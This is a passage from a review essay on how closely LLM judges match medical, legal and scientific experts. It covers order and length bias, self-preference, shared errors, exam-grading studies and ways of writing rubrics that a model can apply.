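### Order, authorship and length

In pairwise judging, the order of the texts can decide the winner. Pakull and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the judges reversed their verdict on 17% to 34% of items. A team can easily detect this by running both orders, and can then score any reversal as a tie.

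The judges' preference for text written by models is harder to remove. Each pair had one discharge summary by a clinician and one by a model. The experts preferred the clinician's summary 84.6% of the time and the model's 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The judge chosen for the substitution test never called a tie and preferred the model's summary 33.7% of the time, more than four times as often as the experts did, though it would have picked the same overall winner. All six judges leaned the same way. When swapping the order of the summaries changed a verdict, the change favoured the model's summary more often than the clinician's. Pakull and colleagues attribute this to surface features typical of model-written text, which is plausible, but they did not test it by altering those features.

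A related cause may explain why GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than with experts in a 2024 study by Szymanski and colleagues. Newer judges match experts much more closely on some tasks, but the German audit suggests that they still overrate polished text.

Some judge models favor longer answers much more than clinicians do. In Williams and colleagues' study of answers to Rwandan health workers, each standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of a higher score from clinicians by 1.20, so longer answers may have been slightly better. The factor was also 1.20 for GPT-5, and it was 1.11 for MedGemma, a medical model from Google. But it was 2.57 for Claude 4.1 Opus and 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though all the judge models were instructed to ignore length.

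### Local knowledge and the option to decline

The Rwandan study is a hard test for judges because it used a broad rubric and a setting that is probably rare in their training data. Clinicians from a district hospital scored about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Models wrote some of the answers and other Rwandan clinicians wrote the rest. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best of five judges, matched the scoring clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma matched them on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on none. The best jury matched them on five, but Williams and colleagues had fitted its weights to the same clinicians' scores, so even that result is probably optimistic.

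A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely within 0.2 points of theirs. This test compares averages, so a judge could pass it while giving its low scores to the wrong answers. On individual answers, the weighted kappa between a judge and a clinician averaged 0.22, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians. (The clinicians had discussed any scores more than one point apart, which would have raised their figure.) In Rwanda, the judges were less prone to being too lenient about missing information than about irrelevant information, which seems to contradict DeLucia and colleagues. The difference between averages and individual answers may explain this too, since the judges could have been about as strict as the clinicians on average without noticing the same omissions.

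Every judge failed on demographic bias (bias related to characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity), giving almost every answer a perfect score while the clinicians saw problems in some. The judges did not fail in this way on the related criterion of whether an answer showed an understanding of the local context. Three of the five judges scored clearly further from the clinicians on Kinyarwanda material than on English material, though GPT-OSS scored closer.

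HealthBench found that GPT-4.1 was on a par with physicians on all 34 criteria tested. Williams and colleagues suggest that the rubrics explain much of the contrast with the Rwandan results. In HealthBench, the judge checks whether an answer meets specific criteria, such as naming the right dose, while in the Rwandan study it scores broad qualities from 1 to 5. A specific criterion already contains much of the expert's knowledge of the case. The Rwandan judges were given four examples of human scores but no national guidelines or information about local diseases, so that knowledge had to come from the models themselves.

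Clinicians also know when a question is outside their expertise. In MedQADE, raters could decline to judge an answer for this reason, and the median rate at which physicians declined rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine judge models declined no more than 0.51% of the time, and the two that agreed best with physicians never declined.

Answering every question doesn't prove that a judge is overconfident. A model with broad knowledge may have less reason to decline than a neurologist faced with a question about paediatrics, and the best judge came close to physician-level agreement while answering everything. If anything, the comparison was slightly unfair to it, because each physician's score left out the answers that the physician had declined to judge. But Philipp and colleagues point out that a judge that never declines doesn't show which cases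 should go to a physician. The team has to find the doubtful cases some other way.

### Would a judge notice its own mistakes?

A judge and the model it grades may have learned from much the same data, and so may have the same gaps. If both have learned an outdated dose, for example, the model could recommend it and the judge could pass the answer. Li and colleagues call this "shared ignorance", and argue that standard agreement metrics cannot distinguish it from accurate evaluation. They have reason to worry that it is common, since GPT models were judges in 36 of the 49 studies they reviewed, and only two studies tested whether a judge favoured its own outputs. However, they did not test for shared ignorance themselves.

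As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, experts spot every error, and the judge never marks a correct answer wrong but misses any error it would make itself.

| | Judge shares 10 of the 100 errors | Judge shares 60 of the 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on wrong answers | 90% | 40% |
| Raw agreement with experts | 99% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.94 | 0.55 |

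Raw agreement barely changes, which supports the argument. But kappa and recall fall sharply, so the claim about standard metrics is too strong when experts catch the errors. The claim holds when experts miss the errors too, when nobody checks the judge against an expert (as in 13 of the 49 studies), or when a team treats agreement between several judges as a sign of accuracy. In the Rwandan study, the average kappa between two judges was 0.53, more than twice the figure between a judge and a clinician.

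A judge can mark down an error it would make itself, because checking an answer is a different task from writing one, especially with evidence at hand. At the Mayo Clinic, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the assistant and the judge, and the judge caught 90% of the wrong answers. It showed no significant leniency, failing 50 answers that the physicians considered correct and passing 35 that they considered wrong. However, the judge could consult guidance beyond what the assistant had retrieved, and the wrong answers included incomplete ones and retrieval failures as well as false statements. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant and judge may still have made correlated errors. Running a second judge from another developer on the same exchanges would have shown whether the 35 misses were errors that only a Gemini model would overlook.

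Other studies looked for self-preference, with mixed results:

- **German audit:** One of the six judges had written the discharge summaries. Other judges leaned towards those summaries more than it did, so recognition of its own text can't be the main reason for the preference.
- **Rwandan study:** Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 favoured answers from their own model families, GPT-OSS showed no clear preference, and MedGemma rated its own family lower. Clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured its own family.
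- **MedQADE:** Four of five judges were more generous to their own answers than judges from other families were, by 8 to 16 percentage points. But the calculation doesn't allow for how generous each judge was to everyone else, so a judge that was lenient with all answers would also appear to favour itself.

Self-preference is only indirect evidence, though. A judge that doesn't favor its own answers may still overlook the same errors as every other model. The result on demographic bias fits this, since judges from three developers all missed what the clinicians saw. If models from all developers share many of these gaps, choosing a judge from a different model family, as Li and colleagues recommend, will help less than hoped.

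Asking the judge model the same questions that the graded model answered would directly test whether shared ignorance is a serious problem. If it is, the judge should miss far more errors on the questions it gets wrong itself. MedQADE has most of the data needed for this test, because five models both answered and judged the same questions, and physicians labelled the answers.

Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which a GPT-4o judge detected errors that human reviewers had missed, such as the inclusion of drugs that are not for asthma. Factual disagreements between a judge and an expert are therefore worth rechecking before counting them against the judge.

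### Which failures will better models fix?

Errors caused by gaps in medical knowledge or careless reading are the most likely to become less common as models improve. In MedQADE, the two smallest judges had kappas of 0.33 and 0.44, compared with 0.69 for the best. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so the figures probably understate how well a judge can now do such tasks.

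A model that is stronger in general isn't always a better judge. The German audit tested two versions of one large model, one of which reasons at length before answering. With the same prompt, the reasoning version caught 62% of the serious errors and the other version caught 90%, although the reasoning version raised fewer false alarms. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on open-ended medical questions in French. MedGemma-27B and Qwen-80B agreed best with the experts, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the same MedGemma model had the lowest recall in the German audit and changed its verdict most often when the order was reversed. Agreement in the French study also varied substantially with the model that had written the answers, so a team that replaces the model it is grading should check its judge again.

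A more capable judge may still be too harsh or too lenient overall. In Rwanda, GPT-5 scored much more harshly than the clinicians and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more leniently, though both were among the leading models of their time. Developers can correct for a consistent bias like this if they have some expert scores for comparison.

A better model can't supply facts that the judge never receives. Ibuprofen may be fine for one patient and dangerous for another with kidney disease, and the judge can't tell from the question and answer alone which patient the advice is for. None of the 49 studies in Li and colleagues' review assessed whether judges took account of the patient's history, other illnesses or medication. Earlier conversation can matter just as much. Williams and colleagues cite a chatbot that listed tall bridges on request, which is alarming only to someone who knows that the user had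 just mentioned losing their job. The judge therefore needs the relevant parts of the patient record, the whole conversation and the local guidelines. A better model might notice when such information is missing, but this helps only if it then declines to give a verdict, which the judges in MedQADE seldom did.

The false alarms about completeness have a different cause. Even with all the facts, a judge may fail to distinguish omissions that clinicians consider dangerous from those they would accept. Clinicians have to specify the difference in written criteria or examples.

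## How closely do judges match lawyers and scientists?

Results vary more in law than in medicine. On one set of German exam scripts, a judge model agreed with the examiner as closely as trained human graders did. On a Polish exam, a judge model gave 85 out of 100 to a script that the examiners had given 8. Most of this research uses exams because they come with reference answers and experienced markers.

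### Failing scripts that a judge passed

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three language models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model drafted a judgment on the same case. The official examining committee marked the drafts out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then marked them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. Each table cell gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

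| Script by | Legal provisions (max. 30) | Analysis of facts (max. 30) | Language (max. 10) | Total (max. 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The committee found that Claude had cited articles that don't exist, that GPT-4.1 had relied on irrelevant case law, and that Bielik, a small Polish model, had only repeated provisions named in the case file. GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30 for their use of the law. The examiners admitted that some of the drafts had looked sound to them too until they read them more closely.

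Across the three scripts, GPT-4o awarded 188 more points than the committee, including 84 for legal provisions, 62 for the analysis of facts and 16 for logic. Karp and colleagues attribute most of the gap to provisions and the flow of the reasoning, but these scores suggest that the analysis of facts contributed more than the reasoning did. It is more surprising that GPT-4o missed errors about facts, since the correct analysis should have helped it find them.

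Three scripts on one case are far too few to estimate how closely a judge matches examiners in general, and GPT-4o is an old model. The committee presumably knew it was marking machine-written scripts. But the gap is too large for ordinary differences in strictness to explain. One likely cause is that the criteria set a maximum mark for each heading but no deductions. An examiner knows that an invented article is a disqualifying error, but GPT-4o could not have learned this from the listed criteria.

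### Swiss exam answers

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from the same judge model, GPT-4o, on a benchmark drawn from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Two team members with doctoral-level legal training refined the judge's prompt on a pilot sample. A key difficulty was deciding how heavily to penalise errors such as made-up citations. GPT-4o still marked too generously, but by 1.19 points on a ten-point scale, compared with an average of 63 points out of 100 in Poland. The tasks differ too much to credit the prompt with all of the improvement.

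To test the judge models, three Swiss-trained lawyers, all co-authors, scored 50 model-written answers against the professors' solutions, which took each of them about ten hours. Pairwise correlations between their scores were 0.66 to 0.75, but the average weighted kappa, which is also lowered by differences in strictness, was only 0.49. The pair with the highest correlation also had the largest average difference in marks, 2.14 points, so one of the two was probably consistently stricter.

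Fan and colleagues then ran a replacement test, which leaves out one of three experts and checks whether the judge's scores are closer than that expert's to the average of the other two. A judge passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the experts. Where the table lists several models, the judge's score is the lowest score any of them gave.

| Judge | Experts it beat, out of 3 | How often it was closer than the expert |
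|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 76% |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B | 3 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B | 0 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 53% |
| A score of 3 for every answer | 0 | 51% |

In the detailed results from Fan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B together beat none of the experts without a margin of tolerance, although the researchers write that the pair surpasses the experts. This matters to anyone who wants a judge made only of open-weight models.

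Matching a trained lawyer is a low bar, because the lawyers' own marks differ by almost two points on average. Giving every answer 3 out of 10 without reading it comes closer to the other lawyers' marks than a lawyer does about half the time (last row). The best judges do comfortably better than that, but they don't reach the limit set by noise in the experts' marks. With an average correlation of 0.70 between experts, the limit for a judge's correlation with the average of all three is about 0.94. On the 37 German questions, four judges reached 0.72 to 0.84. On the 13 English ones they reached 0.88 to 0.94, but 13 questions are too few to show that the judges are better in English.

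There are two reasons to expect somewhat worse agreement elsewhere. The experts had seen the judge's prompt before they marked, so they and the judge used the same instructions. And Fan and colleagues chose their panel of three models from 12 set-ups they tried on the same 50 answers. They also found that the judges matched experts less well on answers written by people, which are shorter than the model-written answers the prompt was designed for.

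### German exam scripts and the value of pooling

The closest match in law comes from *GradeLegal* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 models on grading German law students' scripts on Germany's 0-to-18 scale. Sixteen scripts dealt with a public-law case about a ban on feeding pigeons, and 71 with a criminal-law case involving a doctored inspection sticker and a false alibi. The models saw no graded examples. The table shows the weighted kappa between the human grades and those of GPT-5, the best model.

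| What GPT-5 received with the case and script | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.576 | 0.309 |
| Full instructions and a sample solution | 0.793 | 0.392 |
| Full instructions and a rubric | 0.846 | 0.557 |
| Full instructions, solution and rubric | 0.911 | 0.599 |

In public law, human assistants who had the rubric also agreed with the instructor at a kappa of 0.911. The match is impressive, but it is based on only 16 scripts. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.76 to 0.97.

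For criminal law the same calculation gives 0.43 to 0.73, so the difference between the two sets is probably real, but it may have little to do with criminal law. The criminal law scripts are more than four times as long, and students wrote them at home over several months. Research assistants graded them, and a legal expert compiled the rubric from the instructor's guidance, so the rubric may not weight the points as the instructor would have. Nobody measured how well human graders agree on these scripts either, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the judge. German examiners can differ widely. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by the same group, cites research in which many markers graded the same law answers, and the harshest and most generous marks were 6.47 points apart on average.

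Providing the rubric and solution did not help every model. In public law, GPT-5.1 fell from 0.596 to 0.361 when it received them, although GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both improved. A team that upgrades its judge therefore can't assume that the same materials will have the same effect on the new version.

Zubaer and colleagues also pooled open-weight models in threes. The largest gain was in criminal law, where taking the lowest of three smaller models' grades raised kappa from 0.336 for the best of the three alone to 0.488. The claim that pooling adds up to 0.15 comes from this result. Pooling the same three models added only 0.04 in public law. Taking the median of three larger models' grades added 0.01 in criminal law and 0.09 in public law. The team chose the models by how well they had graded these same scripts, and tried two ways of combining them, so these gains are probably a little too high.

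GPT-5 alone did better than the best pool in both subjects, so *GPBAM* goes too far in saying that a pool tracks examiners more closely than any single model. Pooling is more useful to a law faculty that must keep scripts on its own computers and so can't use GPT-5. Taking the pool's lowest grade works only if the judges tend to be too generous, because a single harsh judge would decide most of the grades.

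In *GPBAM*, three open-weight judges scored essays by 32 models on 81 public-law cases. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but agreed less about individual essays (0.78 to 0.81). No lawyer graded any of the essays, so these figures measure only how closely the judges agree with one another.

In a partial check, Zubaer and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, grade 21 of the essays. It ranked them much as the panel did, but the scores diverged towards the top of the range. Its written verdicts suggest that the panel was too forgiving of invented provisions and reversed conclusions, the kinds of error that GPT-4o overlooked in Poland. However, Opus 5 is also a model, not an examiner, and may simply be strict.

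Other exam studies report figures between the extremes. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study by Cope and colleagues of 205 answers from four US law exams. GPT-5's correlation with the professors' grades reached 0.93 with a detailed rubric and 0.80 without one. *GPBAM* cites BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases, where the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 with those of human markers.

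### Drafting appeal judgments in China

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real Chinese appeals, which are less tidy than exam questions. The models received the first court's judgment and any new evidence, and drafted the appeal court's decision. DeepSeek-V3.2 compared each draft with the real decision and scored it from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Four legal experts reviewed a random sample of 50 cases.

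The judge model's rank correlation with the experts was 0.770 for the verdict, 0.710 for reasoning, 0.630 for the use of law and 0.453 for facts. For predicting whether the appeal court would uphold or reverse the first judgment, kappa was 0.452. This is moderate on the usual scale, though Yang and colleagues call it substantial, and one would expect a judge model to do well on a yes-or-no question.

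The high figure for the verdict may be partly due to the rubric. A draft that upholds a judgment when the real court reversed it must score 0, whatever its other merits, and the best system tested got the direction right only about two-thirds of the time. If the experts applied the same rule, those zeros alone would have produced a good deal of agreement. The score for facts depends largely on whether the draft picked up the new evidence, so it partly measures omissions, which judge models in medicine also handled badly. Yang and colleagues don't report how far the four experts agreed with one another, so these figures can't be compared with agreement between humans.

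### Scientists

Judges match scientists' preferences less closely. In *SciArena* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues describe a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The first release had more than 13,000 votes from 102 researchers. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, picked the researcher's preferred answer 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

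Disagreement among the researchers explains only part of this. Their weighted kappa with one another was 0.76, while 65.1% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.30 if both answers in a pair were equally likely to win. A judge could therefore do much better, and models have improved considerably since o3. However, a vote records which answer a researcher liked, and a busy researcher may not have opened the cited papers.

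Judges agree with experts much more when they grade whether somebody has done a specified piece of work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The team worked with the papers' own authors to write rubrics that divide the replications into 8,316 small requirements, each graded pass or fail. On a few attempts that human experts had also graded, a judge based on o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83. The judge cost about $66 per paper, while an expert needed tens of hours. Each paper has more than 400 requirements on average, so a few attempts provide many labels, but they are weak evidence of how well the judge would grade an unfamiliar kind of paper.

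Agreement is much lower for research proposals. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write or review ideas. They split the reviewers of each idea into two groups, which agreed 56.1% of the time on which ideas were among the best and which among the worst. Chance agreement would be 50%. The best of five LLM judges agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time.

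The gap of under three points is almost no evidence of near-human performance, because the proposal reviewers barely agreed with each other. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at one major conference and 71.9% at another. This suggests that experts find proposals harder to judge than completed studies, and that a few proposal reviews would be mostly noise as training or test data for a judge.

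### What a reference answer supplies

A reference answer lets a judge do part of its task by matching texts. The *GPBAM* judges gave full marks to every case's official solution when it was graded as an essay, and zero when the essay was the official solution to a different case, although both were expert legal writing in the right format. This took little legal knowledge, because the judges could compare the essay with the official solution. *SciArena*'s judges had no reference answers.

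But a reference answer doesn't show how many marks each error should lose. In Poland, GPT-4o was given the correct analysis and still passed every script. For GPT-5, the rubric helped more than the sample solution in both German subjects, probably because a rubric states which points earn which marks. Zubaer and colleagues note that a rubric also takes less effort to write than a full solution, so a team that can write only one should probably start with the rubric.

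Reference solutions are also a problem when several answers are defensible. German students can reach the same conclusion by different legally coherent routes, but a solution usually follows only one. One of the Swiss model answers, on arbitration, notes that the federal court's view is disputed. A judge that compares answers with the solution too literally would mark down a student who argued well for the other side. The *GPBAM* prompt tells judges to accept departures from the solution if they are legally sound. This is fair to the student, but it requires the judge to have the knowledge that the solution was meant to supply. It would be safer for the experts to note in the solution which points are open and what a good argument on each side looks like.

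This problem is worse in science. A judge can look in the code and logs to see whether a replication produced the reported figure, which is a narrow question. Whether a study is sound depends on what could have gone wrong, including things the paper doesn't mention. Its significance depends partly on what other researchers later do with it, so even a perfect reviewer could not be certain of it at the time.

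Legal writing also contains narrow questions, and some of them don't need a judge model. A program can check whether a cited article exists, which would have caught some of the errors that GPT-4o missed in Poland. A lawyer, or a judge model trained on lawyers' annotations, still has to decide whether the article applies to the facts.

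## How is expert judgment turned into a rubric that a model can apply?

An expert who can explain what is wrong with an answer may not need to label the next hundred answers with the same fault, because a written criterion applies to every later output, while a label covers only one. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to write rubrics for AI-drafted notes on 823 patient encounters. Each rubric took about 18 minutes, and a judge model then used it to score 70 notes, ten from each of seven versions of the software. With labels alone, clinicians would have had to read the notes again for every new version.

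A criterion also gives the reason for a verdict. If a pharmacist fails an answer about painkillers without saying why, the problem could be the dose, a missing warning or the tone, and a developer might need many more labels to find out which.

But experts can't write down everything they know. Shah and colleagues surveyed their clinicians, who said the hardest judgments to turn into criteria were about treatment plans discussed during the visit, who had said what, and the patient's emotions. Experts also tend to list what a good answer contains and forget to list what might make it worse. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid still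 gets full marks.

If the true score is a weighted sum of every criterion an expert cares about, a rubric that omits some criteria can be wrong by as much as the total weight of those criteria. Rezaei and colleagues use this idea in a proof about rubrics used as training rewards.

Writing expert judgment down as rules can also improve it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple mechanical rules often beat the unstructured judgment of clinicians. An expert who applies a written rule is less likely to judge the same case differently when busy.

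### From interviews to a fixed standard

Goldfarb and colleagues work at Forum AI, a company that builds judge models with panels of experts. They tested their procedure on AI models' answers about news and politics. It has five steps:

1. Senior practitioners review the same AI-written answers and explain their verdicts. Interviewers ask what they noticed, how the answer compares with others and what would have changed their minds. Concrete answers bring out distinctions that an expert might not mention if asked for general principles.
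2. A small in-house group looks for reasoning that recurs across the interviews and drafts standards from it. Each standard has a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons. The group revises the drafts against examples until outside experts can apply them consistently.
3. Two experts who did not write the standards label the same answers independently. Their Krippendorff's alpha has to reach 0.67. If it doesn't, senior experts study the disagreements and revise the standard or its scale. The team adds extra examples of rare categories so that it can test those too.
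4. A senior expert settles each remaining disagreement. If a question divides reasonable experts, a larger group discusses it and takes a vote if necessary.
5. Engineers adjust the judge until it reproduces the settled labels, starting with the standard on which it does worst. After each change, a person reads the record of the judge's steps. The standards themselves no longer change.

The rule in the last step is important because making the standard easier for the judge to apply can raise its agreement with experts without improving the judge. For example, if a judge kept confusing think tanks with scholarly journals, merging the two categories would raise its score but lose a distinction that the experts wanted.

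The experts settled on six types for the sources cited in news answers: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial and informal. They added a yes-or-no flag for state-controlled outlets, which applies to Russia's RT but not to the BBC, because the BBC is publicly funded but editorially independent. Ordinary code then combines the labels into a score from 0 to 100 using the experts' formula.

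Judging neutrality required a flowchart because the right behaviour depends on the question. If a user asks for the case for one side, a one-sided answer counts as neutral and a refusal does not. Answers that fail the neutrality test also get a label for political lean.

The table shows results on held-out test sets. The first F1 column gives more weight to common categories, and the second weights all categories equally.

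| Standard | Items | Alpha between experts | Judge's F1 (by frequency) | Judge's F1 (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source type | 146 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| State control | 147 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Neutrality | 159 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Political lean | 99 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

These are good results for categories that require some judgment. The judge did somewhat worse on the less common types of source, and the experts fell just short of the team's threshold on political lean. The alpha for state control is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.83) because few sources in the test set had the flag.

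Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that their judges match expert consensus. But they report agreement between experts as alpha and agreement between the judge and experts as F1, so readers can't tell from the table whether the judge agrees with experts as well as experts agree with one another. Reporting alpha for the judge on the same items would have allowed this comparison.

Even with the written standards, experts still had to label items. For sources alone, two experts each labelled about 230 items for tuning and 150 for testing, or about 760 labels in total before any adjudication.

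### How much did the experts add?

Goldfarb and colleagues asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build judges of source quality without experts. Each agent received a short task description and some examples, wrote its own rubric with a five-point scale, and revised it once. The judge built with experts also used Claude Code.

| Measure | Built with experts | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
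|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking individual sources (Spearman) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sources (Spearman) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The first row overstates the benefit of expertise. The team counted a source as bad if it fell into one of the experts' own categories: commercial, informal, state-controlled or writing outside its main area of competence. The agents never saw this definition, so an agent with a different but sensible view of source quality could have scored close to zero.

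The agents also had no gold labels, while the other judge had about 230 labelled sources and more rounds of revision. The experts' reasoning, their labels and the extra revision could each explain part of the gap. A fairer test would give one agent only the written standards and another only the labels. Goldfarb and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and plan to separate these effects. For now, their claim that prompt engineering can't replace expert reasoning is too strong, because the agents had only one chance to revise.

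The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that someone has to write down an organisation's definition of a bad source, because a capable model won't guess it.

The correlation of 0.37 for whole answers is more worrying, because users read answers, not isolated citations. The judge is much worse at telling a well-sourced answer from a badly sourced one than at sorting individual sources. Averaging over several sources usually makes a score more reliable, so the correlation for answers would normally be higher than the 0.76 for individual sources. Perhaps most answers cite a similar mix of sources, which would leave few real differences to rank.

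Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the result. It keeps its test sets private so that AI developers can't optimise for them, which is reasonable but means outsiders can't check the figures.

### One rubric for the task, or one for each case?

Forum AI's standards apply to any answer about the news, and the PDSQI-9, a nine-item instrument for rating clinical summaries, is similarly general. Experts write such a rubric once, but the judge model has to decide how it applies to each case. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts a general criterion, "include all relevant clinical facts", with one for a particular user, which calls for guidance on the dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) for a body weight of 50 kg. With the specific criterion, the judge doesn't have to work out which facts are relevant, but an expert has to write new criteria for the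 next case.

Shah and colleagues tested case-specific rubrics on Hyperscribe, a product of the company Canvas Medical that turns recordings of consultations into draft entries for the patient's record. Two clinicians worked on each case independently. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five draft notes, and picked the best and the worst. They then wrote weighted criteria, usually about five. A judge model gives each criterion a value s between 0 and 1, and the note's score is:

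score = 100 × Σ(w × s) / Σw

where w is the weight of each criterion. The team accepted a rubric only if the worst note's highest score in three runs was below the best note's lowest score. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Other teams could easily copy this check, which catches rubrics that don't express what their authors prefer, or that the judge can't apply.

The test is still easy, because the best and worst notes are often far apart and the clinicians knew which two notes the rubric had to separate. The median gap of 83 points between those notes is therefore partly a result of the test's design. Where the notes were close, one reviewer complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference".

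A harder test is whether two clinicians' rubrics for the same case rank ten other notes in the same order. Shah and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions of Hyperscribe and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means that the two rubrics ordered about 71% of pairs the same way. A case-specific rubric thus depends considerably on who wrote it, so a team with one rubric per case has one clinician's opinion of that case.

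The researchers also had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for each case. Each one cost about 2 cents. A clinician's rubric cost $29.50, or about $56 if the whole cost is spread over the 1,646 rubrics the team used. In the first four versions, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics less well (0.34 to 0.44) than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. In the last three, they agreed as well or slightly better (0.42 to 0.46).

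Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to improvement in the model-written rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, apparently for use with all seven versions, so the rubrics can't have improved. The notes had changed, and most now scored close to 100%. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what was already in the record. Once most notes met the other criteria, these two may have had more influence on the ranking. Canvas Medical funded the study, and several of the clinicians who wrote rubrics are co-authors.

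*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* gives another reason for caution about model-generated rubrics. Scores from rubrics written by one model, Qwen3.8-27B, correlated moderately with expert scores, but revising answers to pass these rubrics did not improve their scores on the expert rubrics. The paper concludes that, for the task and model it tested, generated rubrics are mainly useful for detecting when answers get worse.

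As a compromise, a model can draft the criteria and experts can edit them. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 5,200 invented patients to test whether a model playing the doctor asks the right questions. One model drafts criteria from clinical guidelines, a second scores the drafts, and those below a threshold go back for revision. Three experts then independently vote to keep or delete each criterion and suggest changes to its wording. A criterion stays if at least two experts vote to keep it, and overlapping criteria are then merged.

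Voting on criteria is quicker than writing them, but more than 60,000 criteria at three votes each still require at least 180,000 votes. Voting is also better at removing bad criteria than at finding missing ones, because an expert who reads a plausible list may not notice that an essential question isn't there. Asking each expert to name the essential questions before seeing the draft would help. When three judge models applied the finished criteria, their majority vote reached an F1 of about 0.75 to 0.79 against experts.

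### Rubrics from court records

Sometimes experts have already explained their reasoning for another purpose. A court judgment, for example, sets out what each side argued and why the judge accepted or rejected it. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used a language model to turn 24,406 Korean judgments into a dataset of rubrics called LEGIT.

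Each rubric is a tree. In one case, a family sues an insurer for payment after a death. The top node is the claim that the insurer must pay. The question below it is whether the policy covers the death, which depends on whether there was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Whether the accident was external depends on whether the person choked or had an existing illness. For every issue, the tree contains the party's argument and the court's conclusion.

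A judge model then reads another model's analysis of the same facts and checks whether it addressed each issue and reached the court's conclusion on it. The correct final order earns 5 points. If there are N issues below the top one, addressing each one earns 2/N points, and reaching the court's conclusion on it earns another 3/N. For example, if there are four such issues, an analysis that gets the final order right, addresses three issues and is correct on two of them scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8 out of 10.

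To test the rubrics, Lee and colleagues split seven Korean lawyers into two groups, which graded answers to the same 44 problems, containing 300 issues. The two groups' scores agreed with an alpha of 0.87. The test took less than 13 hours of lawyers' time and cost about $2,400. Commercial judge models' agreement with the lawyers ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. Among Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, the 12-billion-parameter version reached 0.53 and the 4-billion version only 0.20, so even a detailed rubric doesn't make up for a weak judge model.

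The lawyers' alpha is impressive, but it probably makes the rubrics look somewhat more reliable than they are. Half of the score depends on the final order, which is easy to check against the real one, and this version of alpha squares the differences between scores. Agreement on the order can therefore outweigh a lot of disagreement about the smaller issues.

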